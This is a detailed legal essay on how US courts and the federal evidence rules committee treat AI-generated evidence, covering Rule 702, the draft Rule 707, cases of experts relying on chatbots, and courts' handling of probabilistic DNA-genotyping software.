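Rule 702 governs testimony by experts who rely on AI. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules considered moving this testimony to proposed Rule 707, which would cover AI output offered without an expert, but decided that the move would only cause confusion.

The judge first has to work out what the examiner's method was. If the agent reached the conclusion and the examiner read its report and agreed, the method was the agent, and the *Daubert* questions apply to the agent. The examiner will probably call her method a review of server logs, which examiners have done for decades and which no judge is likely to reject.

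**Testing.** The judge needs a validation study, which tests the method on cases whose true answers are known. A high score on a coding benchmark does not help, because the agent was not writing code. Suppose the vendor staged 100 data thefts, the account's owner was the thief in 90 of them, and the agent named the right person 90 times. A program that always blamed the account's owner would have scored the same. The judge should ask how the agent did in the ten cases where somebody else had used the account, because that is the former employee's defence.

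The test data also matter. Under the Committee's draft note to Rule 707, which borrows Rule 702's requirements, judges should consider whether anyone has validated the process in circumstances similar enough to the case. A result from 20,000 lines of staged logs on a tidy test network may not hold for two million lines from a real payroll server where colleagues shared passwords.

**Error rate.** An overall error rate mixes thefts the agent missed with people it wrongly accused, and the second figure is the one the former employee cares about. Small tests also reveal less than they seem to. Suppose the agent accused nobody wrongly in 50 staged cases. If its true rate of false accusations were about 6 percent, it would still get through 50 cases without one about 5 percent of the time:

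0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.045

Even if a tool makes no false accusations in 50 test cases, its false accusation rate could be roughly one in 17. To rule out a rate above one in 100, the vendor would need about 300 cases without a false accusation.

The opinion comes from the agent and the examiner together, so the relevant error rate is the pair's, and probably no one has tested them together. The examiner's review might catch most of the agent's mistakes, but if she tends to defer to the agent, the combined rate will be about the same as the agent's.

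**Peer review.** By the time a journal publishes an evaluation, the provider may have replaced the model. The company would need to show that the published results apply to the version that analysed the log, or at least that the differences between versions are unlikely to matter. A vendor's white paper is not peer-reviewed, but it may describe a good test that the defence's expert can examine.

**Standards.** ISO/IEC 27037 gives no procedure for reasoning from a log line to a person. The examiner could partly make up for this with a written protocol that fixes the model version, the prompt wording, the number of runs, and what she will do if the runs disagree. She has to write it before she sees the results, because otherwise she could choose rules to fit them.

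**General acceptance.** Forensic examiners may widely accept AI for deciding which log lines to read first but reject it for naming a culprit. The Committee's draft note uses the term "function creep" for using a tool for a purpose its makers did not intend. In a *Frye* state, general acceptance would be the central question, and the company would probably lose on the agent's naming of the former employee.

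Many of these difficulties disappear if the examiner checks the agent's work instead of repeating it. Advice from two accounting bodies, AICPA & CIMA, compares an AI system to the junior staff on whom forensic accountants already rely. The testifying expert has to verify what others did and understand how it contributes to her opinion. The comparison is useful, although a junior colleague can explain her reasoning and the other side can question her under oath.

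In the payroll case, she would check the agent's work by reading the forty flagged lines, rerunning its searches and looking for anything it missed. She could then testify from her own reading that the account copied the files. The agent's error rate would hardly matter, much as a tipster's reliability would not matter if the lead had come from an anonymous tip.

The expert's reading of the log does not show that the former employee was the person using the account. Unless the expert has other evidence, such as the building's door records or files on the former employee's laptop, her conclusion has the kind of analytical gap the Supreme Court described in *Joiner*. If she tries to fill that gap by saying that the agent reached the same view, she is endorsing the agent's view without adding evidence. *Kumho Tire* suggests asking her on cross-examination whether she would give a client a name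 on this basis if nobody were going to court.

The difference between checking an AI agent's work and repeating it may matter even more in a criminal trial. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a prosecution expert may not pass on an absent analyst's testimonial statements to the jury as the basis for an opinion. Courts disagree about whether the expert may still rely on those statements without repeating them to the jury. If an AI agent cannot make a "statement" in the legal sense, neither the ban on repeating statements nor any limit on relying on them clearly applies to an examiner who repeats what the agent wrote, and the defence would have to depend largely on Rule 702.

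### Experts who leaned on chatbots

Judges have rarely had to apply the *Daubert* questions to a chatbot, because the experts who used one have tended to fail a more basic requirement.

*Matter of Weber*, decided in October 2024 by a New York court that handles estates, concerned a trust's house in the Bahamas, which the trustee sold for $485,000 in 2022. Her nephew, the beneficiary, claimed that she should have sold it years earlier. His expert, Charles Ranson, calculated what the money would have earned in securities and used Microsoft's Copilot chatbot to cross-check his figures. On the stand, Ranson could not remember what he had asked Copilot, and according to Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* (2025), he could not explain its sources or methods either.

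Judge Jonathan Schopf then put the same investment question to Copilot himself on three court computers. eDiscovery Today's *Judge Used Copilot to Check Expert's Work, Got 3 Different Answers* (2024) reports that all three answers differed, ranging from about $948,000 to a little over $951,000. That 0.3 percent spread would be tolerable in an estimate but is odd in an arithmetic calculation. He also asked Copilot whether its calculations were reliable enough for court, and ABA Journal's *When queried by judge, chatbot had less faith in its output* reports that its reply was cautious. The reply is poor evidence of how often the arithmetic is wrong, because a chatbot produces its answer to that question in the same way as its answer to any other.

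In *Matter of Weber* (Schopf, 2024), the judge held that lawyers must disclose an expert's use of AI-generated evidence and that the court should hold a *Frye* hearing before admitting it. This part of the ruling was not needed to decide the case, because the nephew had not proved that his aunt did anything wrong and so there were no damages to calculate. Ranson's figures also had many other faults. He calculated damages from the end of 2004, more than three years before the trust took over the house, and ignored the state of the local property market, including the effects of the 2008 financial crisis.

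Lawyers disagree about how significant the ruling is. McGraw, Ayoub and Afzali (2024), whose firm represented the trustee, read it in *Garbage In, Garbage Out* as requiring a *Frye* hearing for AI-assisted damages calculations. *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, objects to treating AI as special. An expert who calculates returns in a spreadsheet probably has to hand it over, and on this view an expert who asks a chatbot should hand over the queries for the same reason. That seems right about disclosure, but a spreadsheet gives the same answer on all three computers, so a judge has more reason to ask about the chatbot's reliability.

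In *Kohls v. Ellison*, decided in January 2025, Minnesota defended its law against election deepfakes in federal court with a declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies AI and misinformation. He had used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to help draft it, and it cited two nonexistent articles and gave the wrong authors for a third. Hancock stood by his opinions and offered a corrected version. Judge Laura Provinzino excluded the declaration and refused the replacement because the false citations had destroyed his credibility with her. She had no objection to experts using AI if they checked its output. The same day, she denied the request to block the law.

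Other judges have been more lenient about the same mistake. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, quotes a ruling on a Dr. Sawyer, whose report cited sources that an AI tool had invented. The judge declined to exclude Sawyer's opinions because they otherwise rested on sound scientific method, but thought that the defence could cross-examine him about the citations and might deserve its costs. The defence appealed to the district judge, who ended the case on other grounds without deciding the point.

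The two rulings can be partly reconciled. A made-up citation is evidence that the expert was careless, and a judge has to decide whether the carelessness affected the method. The judge in Sawyer's case thought the method held up without the citations. Hancock's declaration was largely a summary of research literature, so an error about the literature was closer to the substance of the testimony.

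Lawyers may not know that an expert they hired used AI. Willkie's *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions to Exclusion* (2025) describes *Khoury v. Intermountain Health Care*, a federal case in Utah about bills sent to Medicare and Medicaid. The plaintiff learned that ChatGPT had helped write the expert's report, which was apparently full of misquotations, only at the expert's deposition, when he was questioned under oath before trial. *Egregious Errors in Expert Evidence*, a law review article, cites the rule of professional conduct that bars lawyers from offering evidence they know to be false and requires them to act if they later learn it was false. A lawyer who never asks the expert about AI is unlikely to discover such errors before offering the report as evidence.

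A striking example comes from Texas. In 2020 an explosion at the Watson Grinding factory in Houston killed three people and destroyed about 200 homes. Homeowners sued 3M, alleging among other things that it had not properly serviced the factory's gas detection system. 3M hired an expert, Autenrieth (Jason according to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial*, Josh according to the AI Incident Database). According to Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* (2026), one of the plaintiffs' lawyers became suspicious of a five-page document in Autenrieth's file. The lawyers paused his deposition for three hours while he gathered 350 pages of ChatGPT logs.

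According to Koebler (2026), the expert asked ChatGPT for a report that would "show how 3M is 0% at fault". He also uploaded photographs of gas detection equipment and asked, "what am I looking at?" The plaintiffs claimed that ChatGPT had produced more than 80 percent of the report.

3M tried to have its own expert disqualified, a request that would normally come from the plaintiffs. The plaintiffs instead called him to the stand and questioned him about the prompts. The jury found 3M 30 percent responsible and awarded $61.5 million, and 3M plans to appeal. Only the jurors could know how much the prompts influenced the verdict.

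A judge applying *Daubert* would easily have found this report's method unreliable. If an expert tells the system what to conclude, it will probably reach that conclusion whatever the facts are, so the result doesn't test the conclusion. The payroll case could easily have a milder form of the same flaw. "Find the evidence that she took the records" invites the agent to build a case against one woman, while "list every account that opened the payroll folder, and anything unusual about each" leaves open the possibility that the contractor took them. The logs in the Houston case came out, so the company should assume that its investigator's prompts may too.

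### Can testing stand in for an explanation?

A common objection to using *Daubert* here is that the Supreme Court designed it for human experts. A judge can ask a toxicologist how she got from results in mice to a conclusion about a patient, and spot the step that does not follow. A language model computes its answer with billions of numerical weights, and nobody can yet fully trace how those weights produced the former employee's name. The Committee partly agrees. Its draft note to Rule 707 advises that if nobody can explain the process, the judge should usually find that the proponent has not shown the method to be reliable.

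The same note lets the proponent's expert instead describe how the developers trained the system and then show, for example with validation studies, that it rarely errs. This is reasonable because testing and error rates are already on the *Daubert* list, and an examiner can test a system and measure its error rate without knowing how it works. Fingerprint examiners cannot fully explain their judgments either, but researchers have measured their accuracy by giving them prints whose source was known. In *Daubert* itself, the manufacturer relied on what had happened to 130,000 patients, which was better evidence than the theory the families' experts offered, based partly on chemical structure, of why the drug might do harm.

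Validation works best as a substitute when the system does one narrow task many times, such as comparing two faces. The tester can collect thousands of pairs, and new pairs will be much like the ones tested. It is much harder to validate an agent that investigates who took a company's payroll records, because each investigation has different logs, staff and suspects, and the agent may take a different route through them each time. Nobody has a thousand solved payroll thefts from similar companies to test it on, and the answers to any published cases may have been in the model's training data.

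A low error rate also makes the evidence harder for the opponent to challenge. Suppose the agent is right in 98 cases out of 100, and the former employee's lawyer wants to show that hers is one of the other two. To do that, he needs to know what the agent relied on. He might find out by asking a human expert, but for the agent he has the log of its searches and a written explanation that may not match how it reached the answer. So validation may be a fair reason to admit the evidence but do little to help the jury decide how much weight it deserves in this case.

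The company does not need an explanation or a validation study for most of the payroll findings, because the examiner can check them against the log. She should probably testify about what the account did and leave out the agent's conclusion about who was using it. The company's lawyer can then argue from the personnel record, and from whatever the police found on the laptop, that the former employee was using the account.

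## What happens when AI output is offered without an expert?

Suppose the company in the payroll case thinks an examiner would cost too much or do badly under cross-examination, so it tries to show the jury the AI agent's report without calling one. Rule 702 applies to witnesses who testify as experts, so a company that calls no expert may never have to show that the agent's method is reliable. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has been studying this gap since 2023 but has not closed it.

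### How the report could reach the jury

The company could use a Rule 902(13) certificate signed by someone from the agent's vendor, or it could call the investigator as an ordinary witness. He would testify that he uploaded the logs, typed a request and printed the answer, which names the former employee.

Her lawyer would have few good objections. The hearsay rule probably does not apply, because the agent is not a person. Rule 701 limits the opinions of ordinary witnesses, but the investigator can reply that he gave no opinion and only reported what appeared on his screen. He can easily authenticate the report because he watched the agent produce it. That leaves Rule 403, which favours admission.

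A judge might still exclude the report by deciding that the investigator is effectively passing on an expert opinion and holding him to Rule 701 or 702. But nothing in the rules clearly obliges her to, and the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules says only that Rule 702 is "not clearly applicable" in this situation. In an abstract reprinted in Solum (2026), *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, Vanderbilt law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that no evidence rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator.

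A witness who knows less about the system may find it easier to testify about its output. An examiner who had studied the agent for years and relied on it would have to satisfy Rule 702, while an investigator who only ran it might not.

### The authentication rule that mentions accuracy

Rule 901(b) lists ways to show that an item is genuine, such as testimony from someone who knows what it is. Under Rule 901(b)(9), a party can describe a process or system and show that it "produces an accurate result". That sounds like the reliability test the former employee's lawyer wants.

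The authentication requirement is a weaker check than it sounds because its standard of proof is low. Suppose the vendor's tester says the agent named the right person in 45 of 60 staged thefts, and the defence's expert says the test was worthless. Under Rule 901, the judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could believe the tester, whereas under Rule 702 she would have to decide for herself whether the method was probably reliable. Rule 901(b) also only lists examples of how to authenticate evidence, so the company offering the report can ignore the example about accuracy and rely on the investigator's testimony that this is the report he printed.

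Edward Imwinkelried, an evidence scholar, wants to repeal Rule 901(b)(9). He argues that the rule's other examples are ways to authenticate a particular letter, recording or photograph, while this one concerns the machine that makes such things. In October 2025 Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts for the Committee, agreed that the provision was misplaced but advised against repeal. He thought parties might need it for simple devices such as electric scales and blood pressure machines.

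An essay in the online Texas Law Review, *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, reports that a search for federal opinions from January 2020 to April 1, 2026 found only nineteen that dealt with the rule, twelve civil and seven criminal. The party offering the evidence relied on the rule in just two of them. In the other seventeen, the judge or the opponent raised it, and in ten of those the judge still found the evidence admissible or potentially admissible. The evidence came from phones, computers, GPS units and, in one case, an Apple AirTag that a witness had used to track missing mail, and none of the cases involved scales or blood pressure machines.

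A few judges did use the provision to demand evidence of accuracy. A New York judge refused to admit spreadsheets of encrypted messages wholesale because the government's certificate did not establish where the information came from or whether it was reliable. A Mississippi judge held that certificates for a UPS truck's movement data were inadequate because they did not address the system's accuracy.

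Nineteen written opinions suggest that lawyers seldom authenticate electronic evidence by proving that a system works, though the sample is small and leaves out oral rulings. Thirteen of the opinions mention the simpler alternative, a witness who knows what the item is and who need not address accuracy. If lawyers treat AI output the same way, the judge may never hear about its error rate.

### The first draft of Rule 707

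The Committee considered adding a paragraph to Rule 702 but drafted a separate Rule 707 instead. Rule 702 had just been amended in 2023, and the Committee thought a passage on machines would fit badly in a rule about experts of every kind.

In May 2025 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8 to 1 to seek public comment on the draft, with the Department of Justice's representative voting against. The committee sent its recommendation to the Standing Committee, which supervises all the federal rules committees, in its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025). The Standing Committee agreed on June 10, and the draft was published on August 15. According to Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule* (2025), leaders of the evidence committee particularly wanted to hear from people in the tech industry. The evidence committee did not regard publication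 as a sign that the draft would go forward, and wanted to learn, among other things, whether the rule was needed.

The August text covered "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, if Rule 702 would have applied to the same content coming from a witness. The judge could admit such evidence only if it met Rule 702's four requirements. The text exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments."

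The draft therefore asked the judge to imagine a person giving the machine's output as testimony. If a human analyst testified that the pattern of logins pointed to the former employee, that would be an expert opinion, so the agent's version would have to meet the same tests as expert testimony. A photograph of a wall clock would not have to meet them, because a clerk who testified that the clock showed ten past nine would not be giving an expert opinion.

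The response to the draft rule was mostly unfriendly at first. Five witnesses testified at a hearing on January 15, 2026, and Bloomberg Law's *Draft Courts Rule on AI-Created Evidence Draws Lawyers' Scrutiny* (2026) describes lawyers as skeptical. Above the Law, a legal news site, noted that plaintiffs' class action lawyers and corporate in-house lawyers were for once on the same side. Overley (2026) reports in *Attacks Haven't Killed Judiciary's AI Rule, May Strengthen It* that a second hearing on January 29 brought the most extensive opposition yet, though he thought the criticism constructive. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) also received more than 70 written comments.

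Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad, since it covers the payroll server's log, phone bills and the date stamps on emails. The imagined-witness test would have kept most such items outside the rule, but lawyers could have argued about each one, and the draft did not define "simple".

Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, proposed covering "computer-generated conclusions" instead. According to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, her recommendations appeared especially influential. Her phrase depends on what the output asserts, not on the technology behind it. The rule would cover "this login was fraudulent," whether it came from a language model or a program written in 1995, but not a log line recording that an account opened a file at 2:14 a.m. The phrase is harder to apply to enhancement, because a sharpened number plate does not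 look like a conclusion even when software has estimated half the pixels.

Other critics feared that the rule would backfire. According to Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026), it would probably encourage parties to bring unreliable evidence to trial. Roth replied in a letter of February 16 that "the status quo already allows" parties to offer machine evidence without an expert. She is right about the law, but a rule that sets out how to do so might encourage lawyers who had never considered it.

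The wording of the four tests also drew complaints. Testimony in the packet that U.S. Courts published for the January 15 hearing urged the Committee to write standards for machine opinions, so that readers would not have to apply terms meant for human experts to models and algorithms. The Committee answered that separate standards would put the same AI output under different rules depending on whether an expert testified.

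### The May 2026 redraft

On May 7, 2026, the Committee considered several new versions by Capra and preferred one that differs from the August text on nearly every point.

| | August 2025 draft | May 2026 redraft |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | "Machine-generated evidence" | A product of "artificial intelligence" |
| Definition | None | Borrowed from a 2020 statute |
| Exempts | Simple scientific instruments | Facts open to judicial notice |
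| Expert | No stated requirement | Ordinarily necessary to show reliability |
| Notice | No requirement | Reasonable notice to the other side |

Clause (a) still treats the evidence as if a witness were presenting it, and repeats Rule 702's four requirements, which the agent's report would have to meet. The Committee writes in its draft note that neither a Rule 902(13) certificate nor a showing under Rule 901(b)(9) would be enough, but that evidence that passed Rule 707 would automatically satisfy Rule 901(b)(9).

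Under clause (b), the company would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain to the judge, before trial, how the system reliably produced the evidence. If she persuaded the judge, the company could then show the jury the report without calling her at trial.

That arrangement could suit the company well, because the jurors would read "she copied the files" and never see anyone struggle to defend it. In *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, Lawyers for Civil Justice asks whether the other side can meaningfully test AI evidence at trial with no sponsoring expert to cross-examine. The Committee concedes the difficulty in its note and suggests that the opponent could call its own expert or impeach the output by exposing inconsistencies, as Rule 806 allows with an absent speaker whose statement comes in as hearsay. If the agent named the contractor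 in one run out of twenty, the former employee's lawyer could show the jury that run, but he would need access to the agent to find it.

In "exceptional circumstances" the judge could rely on other proof of reliability instead of an expert, such as convincing validation tests and objective studies that show a low error rate. The Committee expects this to be rare and writes that the standards will ordinarily be impossible to meet without an expert. A face-comparison program that independent laboratories had tested on millions of pairs of images might qualify. The payroll agent would not, because nobody has tested it on payroll thefts.

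**Notice.** Clause (c) would admit the evidence only if the proponent gave reasonable notice, so that the other side had a fair chance to respond to it. The Committee left the timing flexible but wants arguments about reliability settled before trial. The company would have to give notice that it intends to offer the evidence, but the former employee would have to request its prompts and logs through the ordinary rules on exchanging evidence.

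**Judicial notice.** Judges may accept some facts without proof because nobody could reasonably dispute them. Clause (d) exempts such facts, so a party could use a mapping service to show the distance between two cities without calling an expert. The note instead describes the exemption as covering AI processes whose *reliability* is open to judicial notice. That would be much broader, because once courts had accepted a process, all of its output might escape the rule.

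Clause (e) defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set, wording taken from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. This definition is broad. A ten-line script that flags every login after midnight arguably makes recommendations. A breath-testing device arguably makes a prediction about blood alcohol, and the redraft no longer exempts simple instruments. The Committee wants judges to read the definition together with another passage of the Act, which describes systems that build models from what they perceive and draw inferences from them. The midnight script does neither, so it would probably fall outside the definition. Under Roth's wording, the judge would only need to ask whether "suspicious login" is a conclusion, without classifying the script.

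The redraft appears unfinished. Its note still refers to "machine-generated evidence" in places, including the passage on what judges should tell jurors.

### What the judge would look at

The draft note lists five considerations that the Committee expects to come up in most cases. Two have already come up in the payroll case. One is whether anyone has validated the process in similar circumstances, and the other is what records the system keeps and whether someone can reproduce or audit its output.

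The judge should consider whether the inputs are good enough to produce a valid result, including whether the training data represent the population in the case. For face recognition, the judge should ask whether the developers trained the program on enough faces like the defendant's. For the payroll agent, a comparable question is whether the training data included enough companies with night shifts to account for routine 2 a.m. logins.

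The judge should also ask whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, and whether the opponent and outside evaluators can access it, for example through research licences. A vendor that refuses outside testing would therefore make its customers' evidence harder to admit. This would give customers a reason to buy from another vendor, even without a court order requiring the vendor to allow testing.

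Finally, the judge should consider whether the opponent has learned enough about how and why the process works, including the kind of information that a human expert would have to disclose. This partly makes up for the limited notice clause. If the company withheld its prompts, it would risk having the report excluded, because the judge could weigh the former employee's lack of information against admission.

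These are factors, so a weak answer on one does not exclude the evidence. They also appear only in a committee note. Judges usually treat such notes as persuasive, but they apply the text of the rule.

### Is there a problem to solve?

Some opponents think the existing rules are enough. Above the Law called the draft an answer to "a problem that's not a problem". The Department of Justice, which cast the only vote against publishing it, would have to meet the new standard whenever its prosecutors offered AI output without an expert. In May 2026 its representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, also told the Committee that the existing rules could handle deepfakes, which a companion draft addresses.

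Becker's *Public Comment Proposed Rule 707* (2026), from a law firm, makes the fullest case for keeping the current rules. The firm accepts that a party can shape an AI system's output by wording the prompt, selecting the inputs or asking repeatedly until it gets the answer it wants. It argues that this does not turn the output into human opinion testimony, and that the other side can expose the manipulation at trial, with Rule 403 as a further safeguard. It adds that without a special rule, parties can often seek prompts, inputs and settings through ordinary civil discovery, without the limits that apply to discovery about experts' methods.

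The discovery point is good for civil cases between well-funded parties. It helps much less in criminal cases, where the defence normally cannot demand documents as freely or question witnesses under oath before trial. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association are also most worried about criminal cases.

The sceptics' best evidence is the case-law search from the January hearing, which found no cases. But courts write opinions on evidence when somebody objects, and lawyers tend not to object when no rule gives them clear grounds. Most criminal cases also end in guilty pleas, often before a judge has ruled on any evidence. A defendant who hears that face recognition picked him out may plead guilty without anyone asking how often the program is wrong.

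The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows, Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* takes the opposite view from Becker. The College, an association of courtroom lawyers, endorsed the rule in February 2026, arguing that AI output often works like expert testimony and that parties should not be able to use it to avoid the safeguards for such testimony.

Commenters who wanted a rule disagreed about whether the proponent should always have to provide an expert. Some thought this too strict, because unbiased validation tests can show reliability and because future AI systems might be able to validate themselves, which would make the requirement obsolete. The redraft is closer to the strict position. That seems right for now, mainly because the proponent must also show that someone applied the method reliably to the case. A published study can show how often a tool errs in general,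 but not whether the investigator gave it the whole log or reworded the prompt until the output no longer mentioned the contractor. Somebody has to testify about that, and an investigator with little technical knowledge may not realise which of his choices mattered.

Experts are expensive, so the requirement would hurt some people with little money. Suppose a tenant sues her landlord over a deposit and wants to use his Portuguese text messages with a machine translation. A human translator's work would normally count as expert evidence, so the redraft would apparently require her to find someone who could explain the translation system, and she would be better off paying a human translator.

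Without a rule, however, the party challenging the AI output has to pay to do so. In the payroll case, the former employee would need an expert to show the jury what might be wrong with the report. In a federal criminal case, a judge can authorise public money for an expert if the defendant cannot afford one, but civil defendants generally have no such help. The redraft would make the party that chose to use AI pay first, which is fairer in most cases, though not in the tenant's.

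### Hearsay as an alternative

Bellin thinks the Committee chose the wrong model. In an article forthcoming in the *Harvard Law Review*, he points out that the hearsay rule already covers witnesses who repeat what someone else told them. He would expand the definition of hearsay to include statements by AI, so that "ChatGPT told me she did it" would meet the same objection as "my neighbour told me she did it". Some AI statements would still be admitted, under exceptions that would separate reliable statements from unreliable ones.

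Several hearsay exceptions apply when cross-examination is impossible, including the one for a dying person's statement about the cause of death. Courts admit these statements because the circumstances make them seem trustworthy, and a judge could consider whether the same is true of a machine's output. This weakens the Committee's objection that nobody can cross-examine a program.

The hearsay exceptions might work quite well in the payroll case. One covers records that a business makes routinely, but judges are wary of records prepared for a lawsuit, so the agent's report would probably stay out. Another, Rule 807, admits statements with sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness, which for an AI system would again depend on error rates and validation. A company's own statements do not count as hearsay when its opponent uses them. If an airline's chatbot promised a passenger a refund, the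 passenger could presumably quote that promise against the airline.

For a well-tested tool, Bellin's approach and Rule 707 might therefore lead to much the same inquiry. His approach is more practical for casual uses of chatbots, because a lawyer can object to hearsay in one word as soon as a witness says "I asked ChatGPT". An objection under Rule 707 involves deciding whether the answer would have been expert testimony if a human had given it. Experts could still rely on AI under Rule 702, since they may already base opinions on hearsay if others in their field would reasonably do so.

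Under his approach, someone would still have to decide which programs count as AI, and whether a similarity score or a sharpened photograph is a "statement". The routine exceptions would also need adapting. The one for business records assumes that the information came from someone with knowledge, a description that fits a language model poorly.

### Where the rule stands in December 2026

The Committee decided in May that the redraft had changed too much to go forward without a second round of public comment. Instead of asking for one then, it chose to consult technology experts and lawyers on the text first, in the autumn, as Judge James Dever, who chairs the Standing Committee, had suggested. PolicyRisk's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* (2026) dates that meeting to October 15. Lawyers for Civil Justice describes its symposium as a chance to ask whether the rule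 was necessary.

The Committee seems to have delayed again. By early November, Law360 was reporting a move towards shelving the AI project amid worries about the burden on litigators, the slowness of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. That suggests the Committee had neither sent the redraft out for comment nor formally dropped it. Bellin's abstract, which appeared online on the day of the Boston meeting, treats the federal proposal as having failed after public comment. This is true of the August 2025 text, but the redraft still exists. Any formal recommendation would go to the Standing Committee, which next meets on January 5, 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Judicial Committee Schedules Another Meeting on Evidence Rules*.

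Even if the Standing Committee published the redraft in August 2027, comments would run into early 2028. The Judicial Conference, the Supreme Court and Congress would then each review it, and the Texas Law Review essay puts the earliest possible effective date at December 2029. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) suggests that the delay may show whether the problem is big enough to justify a rule. The delay may also make the redraft obsolete, because it was written mainly for cases where a person runs a program and prints the answer, and AI agents now often run long investigations unattended.

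States write their own evidence rules, and none appears to have adopted an equivalent of Rule 707. The Utah Supreme Court Advisory Committee on the Rules of Evidence (2025) listed a Rule 707 as "in draft" in January 2025, four months before the federal committee's vote, but gave only its number and status. Bellin reports that the states have been unable to agree on a solution. *Matter of Weber*, a New York estate ruling that calls for a hearing before a court admits AI-generated evidence, comes close to Rule 707 in effect, but it is one trial judge's opinion and does not bind other courts.

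## How have courts ruled on findings made by software?

Courts have no special rule for findings made by software, so they have applied the ordinary tests for expert evidence, *Daubert* and Rule 702 in federal courts and *Frye* in some states. Most of the detailed opinions concern programs that interpret mixed DNA. Laboratories bought these programs well before AI agents existed, but defence lawyers raised objections similar to those people now raise about AI. They argued that nobody outside the company could see how the program worked and that most of the people vouching for it had built it.

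### From a chart of peaks to a number in the millions

People's DNA differs at certain places, called loci. At each locus a person has two variants, or alleles, one from each parent. A laboratory measures the alleles in a sample and shows them as peaks on a chart. Blood from one person gives at most two peaks per locus, but a gun that several people have handled may give five. Sutton (2021), writing for a federal appeals court in *United States v. Gissantaner*, explains that five alleles could come from three or four people, because some people's alleles may be missing from the sample. Analysts used to interpret such mixtures by eye, and many laboratories ignored any peak below a set height.

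Probabilistic genotyping software tries a huge number of explanations instead. The analyst tells it how many contributors to assume. It then proposes a set of alleles and a share of the DNA for each contributor, works out what peaks they would produce, and compares those with the real chart. After many thousands of rounds it gives each possible set of alleles a weight. In simplified form, if the suspect's alleles at one locus get 60 percent of the weight, and 5 percent of the population has those alleles, that locus contributes a factor of

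0.60 / 0.05 = 12

to the likelihood ratio. The program multiplies the factors for all the loci, which is why the totals get so large. An average factor of only 3.3 at each of fifteen loci gives about 60 million.

### Gissantaner and the eight or nine cells

Daniel Gissantaner had a felony conviction, so he could not lawfully possess a gun. During an argument, a neighbour told a 911 operator that he had one, and police found a pistol in a chest belonging to his roommate. Officers collected skin cells from the pistol, and an analyst at the Michigan State Police laboratory concluded that three people had left DNA on it. STRmix, a program from a New Zealand government institute, estimated their shares at 68, 25 and 7 percent. Gissantaner's DNA matched the 7 percent share, which amounted to eight or nine cells, with a likelihood ratio of 49 million.

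The trial judge heard experts from both sides, appointed two more and excluded the evidence. She wanted more testing by people independent of the developer, and she thought the laboratory had not shown that STRmix worked with so little DNA. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Michigan and three other states, reversed her in March 2021.

Sutton wrote that the testing factor in *Daubert* is whether scientists *can* test a method. They can test STRmix by mixing DNA from known people in a laboratory and checking whom the program includes. Disputes about how well they tested it are usually for cross-examination. More than fifty peer-reviewed articles had dealt with STRmix, and over 45 American laboratories used it, including the FBI's. The Michigan laboratory had also run its own tests, including one on a mixture in which the smallest contributor supplied 4 percent of the DNA and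 one on a mixture in which the smallest contributor supplied less DNA than the third contributor had left on the gun.

On error rates, he relied on a study that compared mixtures with 300,000 people known not to be in them. STRmix wrongly favoured including about 1 percent of these people, mostly with low ratios. This is decent evidence that false matches become rare as the ratio rises, but it cannot directly confirm a ratio like 49 million. Even if none of the 300,000 people had scored that high, the test could only rule out a false match rate above roughly one in 100,000. For any lower rate, the court was relying on the program's statistical model.

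The appeals judge found it puzzling that the trial judge would trust STRmix's estimate that the third contributor left 7 percent of the DNA, then doubt STRmix because 7 percent was so little. This argument is weaker than it looks, because software can correctly estimate that a person's share of the DNA is small and still be unreliable for comparing that share with a suspect's DNA. The laboratory's tests on comparable samples did answer the trial judge's doubt.

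The laboratory had not given the court the false positive rates from those tests, and Sutton thought the defence could raise this with the jury. Under Rule 702 as amended in 2023, the judge would first have to be satisfied that the evidence was reliable enough to admit. It might well be admitted anyway, but a prosecutor would be unwise to omit the rates.

Even a correct ratio does not settle the main question in the case. Gissantaner lived with the owner of the chest, so his cells could have reached the pistol through a handshake or a shared kitchen. Sutton pointed out that the very small amount of DNA might help Gissantaner at trial.

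### Wakefield and a ratio written backwards

A year later, New York's highest court considered TrueAllele, a rival program from the Pittsburgh company Cybergenetics, in *People v Wakefield*. According to DiFiore (2022), a man was found strangled with a guitar amplifier cord in April 2010, and John Wakefield, who had been seen with him that weekend, told three people he had choked the man. Police took DNA from the cord and from the victim's shirt collar and forearm.

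The state laboratory ignored low peaks, which left usable data at only four of fifteen loci. It therefore produced modest figures for two samples and none for the other two. Cybergenetics ran TrueAllele on the same electronic data, including the low peaks.

| Sample | State laboratory: chance that an unrelated person would fit | TrueAllele: likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Amplifier cord | No figure | 5.88 billion |
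| Collar, outside rear | 1 in 1,088 | 170 quintillion |
| Collar, outside front | No figure | 303 billion |
| Forearm | 1 in 422 | 56.1 million |

For the rear of the collar, the figure rose from about a thousand to 170 quintillion, which shows how much the choice of method can matter for the same sample.

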